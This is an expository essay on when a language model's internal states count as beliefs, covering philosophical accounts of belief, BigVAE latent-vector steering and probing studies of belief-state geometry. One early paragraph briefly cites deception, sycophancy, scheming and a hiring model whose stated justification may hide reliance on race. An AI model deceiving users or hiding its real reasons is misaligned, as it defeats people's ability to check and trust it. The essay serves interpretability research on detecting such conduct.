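# When an internal state that shapes a language model's output counts as a belief

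## Internal states, sampling and what a belief is

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write their answers one word or piece of a word at a time. To produce the probabilities, the network computes many intermediate states, which are long lists of numbers that researchers can read, compare and overwrite while the model runs. Some of these states differ depending on whether a sentence is true, at least for simple sentences. Whether such a state is a belief depends partly on what the network does with it and partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

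Much work on AI safety needs an account of when a model's internal state counts as a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers define deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming in terms of what a model believes and intends. A test for lying also makes sense only if the model has beliefs that its statements can contradict. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more everyday example, in which a company uses a language model to interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and justify the recommendation. If nobody can check the model's internal reasons, nobody can tell whether the recommendation was based on the stated justification or on the candidate's race.

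### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long. At this stage the vector for "Orleans" carries no information about the word before it. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "Orleans" can come to reflect the preceding "New". A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones or from higher layers to lower ones.

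An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. Activations last only as long as the computation does. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. If a model has stored the fact that Paris is in France, the weights hold that fact, and it appears in the activations when a prompt makes it relevant.

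To predict the next token, the model uses only the activation at the last layer and the last position. Call it h. A matrix W, with one row for every token in the vocabulary, turns h into a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W h)

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and W h gives "Louisiana" a score of 3, "the" a score of 1 and "banana" a score of 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually a probable one, and appends it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and this process can be repeated to produce a whole essay.

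The model conditions the next token on the text so far, which means that the probability of each possible next token depends on that text. This dependence runs through h, which is not part of the text. A variable that affects the text without being part of it is called a latent state. Anything that affects the next token must do so through h. Other activations can still affect later tokens, even if they don't affect the next one, because attention makes them available at later positions.

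Influencing a language model's output isn't enough to make an internal state a belief. For example, an activation that encodes whether the prompt ended in a comma affects the output, but nobody would call it a belief.

### Carrying information and being wrong

A tree lays down roughly one ring a year, so the number of rings carries information about its age. Philosophers who work with this notion define it in terms of probability. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) recounts Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that p only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more likely. Suppose a bad drought made the tree skip a ring. A forester who counts the rings will get the age wrong, but the mistake is the forester's, not the tree's.

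Unlike the trunk, a map represents the world as being a certain way, and the world may or may not be that way. What the map represents is its content. If it shows a bridge where the river has none, the map is incorrect, even when nobody is reading it. When a state's content is a claim, that content determines the conditions under which the state is true. A state misrepresents when its content does not hold. Theorists of content disagree about how a vector of numbers could have content of its own, when nobody draws or reads it as they would a map.

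In interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, people often call any internal pattern of activity a representation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for patterns that stand for something, such as Paris or cats. The question of belief needs a still narrower sense, in which a representation is a state that has content and that the system uses because of the information the state carries. The condition about use excludes cases where only something outside the system uses the information. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) mentions animal tracks in snow and a printed dictionary, which a person can learn from even though neither the snow nor the dictionary knows anything. An activation could be in the same position if a probe, a small separate classifier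 trained on activations, can extract a fact from it that the network itself never uses.

A system can also represent Paris without representing *that Paris is in France*. Only the second representation can be true or false, because its content is a proposition, the kind of thing a full sentence expresses. The difference matters because, in Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

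### What belief adds

In *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. People can take other attitudes to the same proposition. A person may hope that it is raining, fear it, imagine it, or suppose it to work out whether the match would be off. All of these attitudes represent rain, so having content is not enough to make a state a belief.

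To count as a belief, an internal state must also be subject to a standard of correctness, which philosophers express by saying that belief aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues ask the reader to compare imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant with believing it. Being false doesn't make the imagining defective, but it does make the belief defective, even if the belief gives the person confidence in the kitchen.

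Belief also guides action. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in there. Beliefs combine with each other, so someone who believes that it is raining and that rain cancels the match will tend to conclude that there is no match and make other plans. People can draw inferences from a supposition too, but someone who merely supposes that it is raining does not fetch an umbrella.

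Belief can come in degrees, which philosophers call credences, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Beliefs can also be standing, meaning held even when not in mind, or occurrent, meaning active at the moment. A sleeper, for example, still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places a neural network's standing states in its weights and its occurrent states in its activations. Research that reads or edits activations is therefore mainly about occurrent states, which are closer to judgments made while processing a prompt than to opinions held for years.

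If belief aims at truth, a language model that has only been pre-trained might have representations but no beliefs. Pre-training, the first phase of training, adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts how existing texts continue. Hofweber and colleagues argue that an internal state of such a model succeeds whenever it helps to predict text. A simple but false picture of the world would therefore not be a failure if it predicted the texts better than an accurate one. They think later training can change this when it rewards truthful answers, because it then selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness.

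Herrmann and Levinstein reject a cruder version of the argument, which says that a model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. This shows that a predictor may track truth, but it does not fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept this and deny that it makes truth the standard. The comparison with evolution is awkward for them too, because if the original purpose of a selection process set the standard for everything it produced, the standard for human beliefs would seem to be reproductive success rather than truth.

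### Three families of accounts

According to representationalism, to believe that P is to have an internal representation with the content P that plays the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) reports that most philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this picture. The representation must be ready for use in inference and in deciding what to do, and philosophers loosely describe such a representation as being in a "belief box". Jerry Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an inner language, while others have thought of them as more like maps. Dretske began with bacteria whose internal magnets steer them toward deeper, oxygen-poor water. The magnets have the function of indicating a direction, so they represent it, but he reserved belief for creatures with an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning and ready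 to guide behaviour. He regarded how rich the set must be as a question of terminology. For a representationalist, examining a language model's internal states is the obvious way to find out what it believes.

Dispositionalists hold that believing P is a matter of being disposed to assent to P, to show surprise if P turns out false, to rely on P in one's plans, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his skull. The old objection is that a belief leads to particular behavior only in combination with other mental states. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas help. Another objection is that some beliefs hardly show in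 behavior, like the private opinion of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. Many later dispositionalists accept both points, so they let the dispositions mention other mental states and count inner episodes, such as silent speech or felt surprise, among the manifestations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls an account "wide" if it includes dispositions to conscious experience and "narrow" if it leaves them out. The choice matters for a machine because, on a wide account, one might have to settle whether it is conscious before settling what it believes.

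Interpretationism holds that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Daniel Dennett's version is based on prediction. For example, if Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, an observer who looks only at the physics of her body will find no pattern, but one who credits her with the belief that a hurricane may be coming will see one easily. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess program would have beliefs by this test. Like Donald Davidson, he also accepts that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes a similar approach. It tests whether attributed beliefs predict a model's choices, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes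 anything.

### Four requirements and one sentence

Herrmann and Levinstein side with the representationalists, for practical reasons. To learn whether a person thinks P likelier than Q, one can offer her a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which she takes. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care. They also thought its behaviour too limited to support much interpretation, a point that has weakened since 2024: Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a goal into parts, write and test programs, and try again when a plan fails. The other half of the reasoning still holds. Researchers with access to a model can inspect every activation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. What Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for is a mechanism by which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false, or marks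 it with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to write. They set four requirements for calling such a state belief-like:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the state should respect negation and logical combination, roughly obey the laws of probability if it comes in degrees, and survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone.
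- Uniformity: one way of decoding should work across subject matters, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should tend to draw on the state, in the way a belief would work, when it determines its output.

A state can meet each of these to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful they think it is to call the state belief-like. They accept that there may be no state in any language model that meets them well enough.

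Some researchers use a much weaker criterion for belief. Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define beliefs as concept representations that emerge inside the model in response to an input. If a user tells a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital, the representations of Paris and New York both count as beliefs, in competition with each other. In Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, two openly available models, the researchers could steer the final answer in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases by strengthening one candidate. That is good evidence that the representations affect the answer. But a representation of New York may be active because the model takes the claim as true, because it is weighing the claim, or because it is about to reject it.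 Yalon and colleagues average their measure over all layers and positions to limit the effect of passing mentions. This helps, but they still decode the name of a city, not a claim about France.

Suppose a model reads "Paris is in France" and, on a separate run, "Paris is in Spain". Its activations differ between the two in much the same way as they do for many other pairs of true and false sentences. When a researcher shifts the activations for the first sentence toward the pattern typical of false ones, the model becomes less likely to write that the sentence is true. Does having a state that correlates with truth and affects what it writes mean that the model believes Paris is in France, or believes anything at all?

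## Latent vectors supplied to guide generation

A latent state is easiest to study when someone chooses it and supplies it to the model. People usually steer a language model with a prompt, but a model that has had only pre-training continues text instead of following instructions, so the guidance has to read as part of the text. For example, a user who wants a therapy dialogue to be a first session might have the therapist ask the client's name, but this also dictates how the conversation opens. A vector supplied alongside the text can guide the output without adding words to the text.

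BigVAE, which its developer built in 2023 on the openly available model Mistral 7B, accepts latent vectors that guide the text it generates. The developer used it to argue that language models have access to what a text is about, and that aboutness is a matter of degree.

### How BigVAE encodes and decodes text

BigVAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an input into a short vector z and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from z. The encoder and decoder share the same Mistral 7B weights, which stay fixed during training, and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained. The encoder takes in 64 tokens at once and, unlike an ordinary language model, lets information flow from later tokens to earlier ones. It outputs a z of 768 numbers, which the decoder uses to write the 64 tokens back one at a time.

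The design follows Tu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *AdaVAE*, who built a similar pair from the older model GPT-2. In their decoder, z supplies extra entries for the attention step, so every position can draw on z as it draws on earlier tokens. Training such a model means maximising

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards reconstruction and is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original text x, averaged over random draws of z. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in z, and training draws each value as μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The second term penalises the encoder for moving the distribution of z away from a fixed starting distribution p(z), which is also standard normal. For a single number in z, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text, the penalty is zero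 and that number carries no information about the text. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3.

If the weight β is too high, the encoder stops putting information into z and the decoder learns to ignore z. If β is too low, the encodings of different texts can lie so far apart that a point between two of them decodes to nonsense. BigVAE's first version used a weight of 0.01, and averaging vectors did not work. The developer reports that raising the weight to 0.1 solved this. According to the model card, *BigVAE Mistral 7B v0.2*, training used a billion tokens of text and took about 24 hours on eight H100 processors.

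In a second phase, the developer froze the encoder, started the decoder's adapter afresh and gave the decoder the preceding text c as well as z. The decoder now had to reproduce the 64 tokens behind z and then predict the next 64. The probability of a text x with n tokens is a product over those tokens:

p(x | z, c) = p(x₁ | z, c) · p(x₂ | x₁, z, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, z, c)

*Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) gives the same product without c. Each factor is the probability of the next token given the previous tokens and z. To generate text longer than one span, the user encodes the latest span, decodes the next one from the resulting z, and repeats.

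The training objective sets a standard of fidelity for z: the decoder should reproduce a given passage from it, whether or not the passage is true. A vector encoding "Paris is in Spain" fully meets that standard if the decoder writes "Paris is in Spain".

### Guiding the text with a second vector

Suppose g is the encoding of a passage that the output should resemble. The developer mixes it with the current vector and then restores the length:

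z′ = (1 − w) z + w g

z″ = z′ · (|z| + |g|) / (2 |z′|)

Rescaling makes up for the length lost when averaging vectors that point in different directions. Two vectors of length 25 at right angles have an average of length 17.7, which may be shorter than any vector the decoder received in training. Multiplying the average by about 1.41 restores its length to 25.

In the model card's sampler, g encodes the topic sentence of a paragraph and w is one half. The sampler writes several candidate continuations, averages their vectors, and decodes the next span from a mixture of 70 percent average and 30 percent topic. Another sampler starts with a low w and raises it by 0.1 each span, so the text gradually approaches a chosen ending. The developer also averaged the encodings of several excerpts from their own essays and found that mixing in that average tended to produce prose in paragraphs.

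Tu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of guidance. They trained another network to produce a z for a positive or a negative restaurant review. A separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 93.1 percent of the reviews that their better version generated, so a supplied vector can control at least one broad property of a text quite reliably.

### The argument that aboutness comes in degrees

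The developer's main evidence was that one vector can produce fitting text in different contexts. They encoded a short description of a water park with soothing green ooze and rumours of monsters, then decoded the vector in two contexts. In a story about revisiting a childhood shop in a lucid dream, the continuation described an ominous place that was green and oozing water, and a rumour that people hold on to about it. In a scripted debate among mathematicians, a speaker asked what this ooze was, then said that people ooze information under stress and that rumours have a miraculous power over us.

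The developer concluded from this that the decoder applies the vector's meaning in whatever way suits the context. Since a modest amount of fine-tuning was enough to produce this behavior, they thought Mistral 7B must already have been capable of it. This second conclusion is weaker than the first, because a billion tokens of training on exactly this task may have taught the adapters a good part of the skill.

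The developer asked why pre-trained models wander off topic if they have access to what a text is about. The developer's answer was that such a model writes toward many plausible continuations at once. Nothing settles which of the possible texts it is writing before it samples the words, and each sampled word rules some of them out. What the text is about therefore becomes more definite gradually as the text grows, and a guidance vector helps by supplying in advance some of the information that would otherwise come from sampling.

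*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) describes ordinary language models in much the same way. In its example, a model trained on positive and negative film reviews picks words and, at each step, infers from them which kind of review it seems to be writing. It never explicitly decides to write a negative one. *Intention Collapse* (2026) instead describes a model that first forms an internal state containing everything it "wants" to convey, and then turns this state into words. But its formula for the output includes a separate term for sampling noise, temperature and the method of decoding. If a different random draw would have turned the review from negative to positive, the state before the first word did not determine which it would be.

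### What the posted samples show

When a reader asked for more concrete examples, the developer encoded a passage whose narrator is happy to get soaked in a sudden downpour. They then sampled four continuations of a story about a little girl walking her dog on a clear day. In the first, the girl admires a purplish patch of turf. In the second, she finds a spring of water and likes getting wet. The third has torrential rain, a dancing girl and a drenched dog, and the fourth has a blinding sun. The developer presented the samples as a lower bound, because the technique had been optimised very little, and pointed out that a first-person passage had carried over into a third-person story. The reader called the third sample good, the second okay and the other two not very good.

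Rain appears in only one of the four samples, but all four contain the words "every part of". That phrase comes from the encoded passage ("Every part of my clothes got soaked") and isn't in the story's opening. So the vector carried over a bit of wording more reliably than anything else. The words "ooze" and "rumour" in the water park examples could also be partly carried-over wording. The girl's happiness, which appears in most of the samples, is no evidence either way, because the opening already describes her and the dog as happy.

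Another reader tried BigVAE for a separate project and found that the vectors did not steer the text very well or reconstruct it. They suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked, but acknowledged that they might have used the code incorrectly. Poor reconstruction would be the more damaging result, because the first phase of training directly rewards reconstruction. The sample on the model card also raises doubts about quality, because "arago" is a spot the characters are looking for, but a few lines later Arago is one of the characters.

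Nobody in the exchange compared the rain vector with an unrelated vector, or with no vector, across many stories. The four samples can therefore show that the vector sometimes brings rain into a story, but not how often.

### Seeds, temperatures and random vectors

Even if the steering worked perfectly, that wouldn't show that the vector was about anything, because many things that shape a model's output are about nothing. For example, a model may write about rain with one random seed and about snow with another. Someone could object that this kind of seed doesn't condition the output in the relevant sense, because it only decides which token is sampled from the model's probabilities, without changing them.

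That objection fails for seeds that go into the model itself. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, fine-tuned Gemma 2B and a small GPT-2 on tasks with many right answers. One task was to name three points that are all connected to each other in a network the model had to learn from examples. The researchers put a string of random characters in front of each training example and gave the model new strings at test time. They had the model always choose the most probable token, which removes randomness from the output step. The answers still varied with the string, and a substantial share were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. The researchers had paired strings with examples arbitrarily, so no string carried any information about the answer beside it. They say they don't understand why the method works, but one of their guesses is that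 the string lets the model settle on a single plan at the start instead of keeping several open.

Temperature is a number by which the sampling procedure divides all the scores before applying softmax. In the New Orleans example, the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 percent at a temperature of 1. They become 98, 2 and 0.2 percent at 0.5, and 63, 23 and 14 percent at 2. The setting affects every word the model writes, whatever the subject. It is also a poor way to choose a subject. *Geometry of Knowledge Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated samples from one prompt tend to be similar in meaning even with random decoding.

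A random vector comes closest to BigVAE's z. *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes generating text without encoding a passage, by drawing a random point from the prior distribution and decoding it. If training has gone well, the text should resemble the training data.

Fleuret built a model around such random draws and tested a small version on strings of 64 underscores, each with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and exclamation marks scattered across the string as noise. He varied how much information about the string the encoder could put into the latent state Z during training. When the limit was very low, the model did not use Z. With a higher limit, Z determined the position of the block, so strings generated from the same Z had their letters in roughly the same place. With a still higher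 limit, Z also encoded the noise. With the highest, Z encoded the entire string, and the model no longer generated correct strings.

In the version where Z fixes the position of the letters, there was no string for Z to describe when it was randomly drawn, so Z could not have been wrong about the string. If Z represents where the letters go, it does so as a shopping list represents groceries. When the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper should correct the basket. A belief is more like an inventory of the kitchen, which is wrong if the cupboards hold something else.

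### What reuse across contexts adds

Unlike a random string, the rain vector encodes a passage about rain. When it works, it brings rain into a story about a girl and a dog, and it should also make a sailor's diary stormy and a weather forecast wet. If it had all these effects, the simplest explanation of them would mention rain. A random string's effects have no such shared explanation, because its effect in one context gives no clue to its effect in another. Related effects across contexts would therefore be some evidence that the decoder treats the vector as standing for something.

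It isn't conclusive. The vector averaged from the developer's essays also works across contexts, but it carries over a writing style rather than a subject. A randomly drawn vector could also happen to land close to the encoding of the rain passage. It would then bring rain into the same stories, even though no passage about rain had produced it. Whether this vector is about rain depends on whether a state's content comes from its history or from how the system uses it, and theorists of content disagree about that.

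A vector's effects also don't guarantee that anyone can read its content. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studies prompts made of learned vectors instead of words. Such a prompt can make a model solve a task even though the words nearest to its vectors seem irrelevant. The paper's hypothesis is that for any text, some vector prompt lies nearest to that text and yet works almost as well as the best prompt for a quite different task.

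Even a vector that stands for rain may not amount to a claim. The girl gets wet in some samples, and the dog or the ground in others. The vector seems to supply the topic of rain and wetness without specifying who or what was rained on, and a topic like that can't be true or false.

### Why narrowing is not believing

The developer is right that a model's possible continuations usually become fewer as a text goes on, but how narrow the range is and what the text is about are separate matters. Lowering the temperature narrows the range without adding content. Repeating a meaningless string of characters ten times does too, because an eleventh repetition is then close to certain. A recipe and a legal contract might also leave equally many continuations open while being about different things.

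Even if the range narrows because of content, so that nearly every continuation says that it rained, the probabilities are still probabilities of words. The model may give "rained" a probability of 95 percent because it is continuing a weather report, a novel about a flood, or the testimony of a lying witness. Of these, only the weather report could justify a credence of 0.95 that it rained, and only if the report was reliable. Mixing in a rain vector raises the probability of rain words in all three texts without giving the model any evidence about the weather.

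A state supplied from outside can still be a belief. If a hypnotist could make someone believe that it was raining, the belief would be real, and the person would take an umbrella. The rain vector lacks a comparable role in the model. In the best of the four samples, the rain has consequences, such as wet streets and the dog's drenched fur. But a novelist who has decided to make it rain works out the same consequences without believing that it is raining.

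## Probabilities over hidden causes that the model computes while reading

With BigVAE, a person picks the passage that the latent vector encodes. A model that reads ordinary text gets no such vector, yet the best guess at the next word often depends on what kind of source is producing the text, which the text doesn't state. A good predictor therefore needs an internal state that summarizes the evidence so far about the source.

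Researchers call one version of this summary a belief state. Since 2024 they have found activations that match it, first in small transformers (the attention-based networks that language models are built on) and then in openly available language models. The term comes from the mathematics of prediction, so its use doesn't settle whether the state is a belief in the ordinary sense.

### Predicting a text by inferring its source

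Suppose a text consists only of the words "rain" and "sun", and one of two sources is writing it. Source A writes "rain" with probability 0.8 each time, and source B with probability 0.2. At the start, both sources are equally likely. The text begins "rain, rain, sun". Source A would write this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and source B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is the writer is now

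0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8

This is the posterior on A, meaning its probability once the evidence is in. The probability that the next word is "rain" is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Neither source writes "rain" with probability 0.68. That number is an average over the two sources, weighted by the posterior, so a predictor that gets it right needs the posterior or something equivalent to it. The predictor needs nothing else from the earlier words. For example, a text consisting of the single word "rain" also gives a posterior of 0.8, so the correct predictions from there on are the same for both texts.

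*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the general formula:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, source) · p(source | text)

The sum runs over all possible sources. A source can be a style, a topic or a task, and some researchers also treat a chatbot's persona as an inferred source. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used this idea to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. On this explanation, the examples reveal which of the many processes behind the training data generated the prompt.

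A model could also select the most probable hypothesis and ignore the rest, a possibility that *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) considers. After "rain, rain, sun", such a model would give "rain" a probability of 0.8, instead of the 0.68 that comes from averaging over the hypotheses, and its predictions would jump whenever a different hypothesis became the most probable. Once one hypothesis is nearly certain, however, selecting and averaging give almost the same predictions. Good predictions on a long text therefore don't show that a model holds a posterior, which is one reason to look at activations.

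### Belief states in a hidden Markov model

In the rain example, the source stays the same throughout. A hidden Markov model (HMM) lets it change. At each step the process is in one of several hidden states, and it emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. The belief state is the posterior over the hidden states given all the tokens so far. Let b(i) be the probability of hidden state i before token x arrives, and let P(x, j | i) be the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j. The new belief state is

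b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of emitting x and ending in j. P(x) is the sum of these numerators over all j, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Two histories can give the same odds for the next token and still call for different belief states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats three steps: a 0, a 1, and a random binary digit. If a reader joins at an unknown point and sees "01", these must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so a random digit comes next. If the reader sees "10", there are two equally likely explanations. Either the fixed 1 came first and the random digit happened to be 0, or a random 1 came first and the fixed 0 followed. The next digit is 0 in the first case and 1 in the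 second, so the odds are even, just as they are after "01".

So after either "01" or "10", the next digit is 0 with probability one half. The digit after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw "01", but has a one in four chance of being 0 if the reader saw "10". A predictor that kept only the odds for the next digit would lose information it needs to predict the following one.

This argument applies most strictly to recurrent networks, which carry only a single state forward as they read. A transformer can also retrieve information from earlier tokens through attention. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is less obvious and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

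### Recovering the posteriors from small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers, 64 numbers per activation and a context of ten tokens to predict sequences from HMMs. The networks were never shown the hidden states. One HMM, Mess3, has three hidden states. Each is most likely to emit a different token, and the process stays in its current state 90 percent of the time. A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The points that can be reached by repeatedly applying the update rule form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

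The researchers ran the network on all possible inputs and calculated the correct belief state for each. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that best predict the belief state b from the activation a:

b ≈ W a + c

The predicted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern appeared gradually over training, so the design of the network alone didn't produce it. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data was about as accurate on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

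In Mess3, belief states and next-token odds are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two a network stores, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Shai and colleagues' second process can separate them because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token odds. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The researchers measured the distances between the states they recovered from the network. Distances between the true belief states matched these with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token odds, so the network was keeping distinctions that made no difference to the next token.

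However, the regression for this second process failed on each layer alone and worked only on the activations of all the layers together. No layer of the network takes that combination as input, so the regression partly assembled the probabilities itself. Shai and colleagues also say they didn't test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact* (2025) claims that ordinary next-token training does not give transformers compact belief states with their own transition rules, and proposes an additional training objective that does. This claim is compatible with Shai and colleagues' result if an ordinary transformer computes the posterior afresh from all the text so far at each position, without updating the previous one.

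Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether a network uses such probabilities to make its predictions. They trained transformers on the joint output of two simple automata that respond to each other. A linear probe recovered a separate posterior for each automaton, with R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the network's posterior for one automaton with the posterior from a different sequence. This closed about 98 percent of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the altered posterior. Partial replacements led to intermediate predictions, as they should if the network computes its predictions from the posterior. The method did not work for every process they tried.

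Separate posteriors also save space. A joint distribution over ten hidden factors with three values each takes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while ten separate distributions take 20. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers store such factors in separate subspaces. This partly answers Shai and colleagues' concern that the belief states for natural language would have far more dimensions than a model's activations.

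### Language models reading letters and numbers

These small networks learned one process over a long training run. Balcells and colleagues tested whether existing language models do something similar with a process that first appears in the prompt. They gave six open models, the largest with nine billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, 30 of them newly designed. The model has to infer both which process is producing the letters and which hidden state that process is in. Linear probes recovered the posterior over hidden states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. Replacing the posterior in the activations with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, while inserting the correct one left them about as good as before.

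Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a simple method that uses only the last three to five letters. Further readouts trained on the model's activations usually predicted better than the model itself. A model's activations can thus contain more information about a source than the model uses in its output.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, prompted Llama-3.2-1B with whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the mean and spread of the model's probabilities for the next one were close to those of the curve. The activations for different means lay along a bent line. Moving an activation halfway along the straight path from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 produced a mean of 500 but greatly widened the spread. Moving it along the bent line kept the spread much closer to its original value of 100.

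In another test, the numbers had a mean of 300 for the first thousand and then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of the model's output caught up quickly, while the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. An ideal observer who assumed that the source never changes would have averaged all the numbers, so 100 numbers after the switch it would still have expected a mean of about 336. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is not such an observer. But it could still be Bayesian, because an observer who thought that sources sometimes change would also have dropped the old mean quickly.

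Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that depends less on such assumptions. When the order of the data doesn't matter, as in the rain example, Bayesian readers can't expect their own predictions to drift in a particular direction. After "rain, rain, sun", the reader in that example gives "rain" a probability of 0.68. If the next word is "rain", the probability that the word after it is also "rain" rises to about 0.765, and if the next word is "sun", it falls to 0.5. Weighted by how likely each case is, the average is still 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. Falck and colleagues found violations of this rule in the models of the time and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Balcells and colleagues claim only that it approximates Bayesian prediction, and a state can closely resemble a posterior without obeying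 all the laws of probability.

### Stories and a planted variable

Stories are closer to ordinary reading than letters and numbers are. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, a boy named Samuel falls down a hole, finds some trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when Samuel fell down the hole and recovered when the creatures got out.

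They also ran the model on the stories without a question and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations. The typical error was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the activations already contain most of what goes into the rating before the model is asked for one. Adding a vector for sadness to the activations raised the sadness ratings, and it also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings.

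Bigelow and colleagues call the ratings beliefs, but a model can get the same rating whether its probabilities are concentrated or spread out. Each rating is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the model's probabilities and divided by ten. A model that puts all its probability on 5 gets 0.5, and so does a model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 10. A posterior would distinguish these cases. The ratings also concern the story's mood, which can be sad whether or not Samuel exists.

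*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes a Bayesian explanation in which adding a steering vector works by changing the prior probabilities of latent concepts. In the rain example, raising the prior on source A from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift its posterior after "rain, rain, sun" from 0.8 to 0.97, although the text contains no new evidence.

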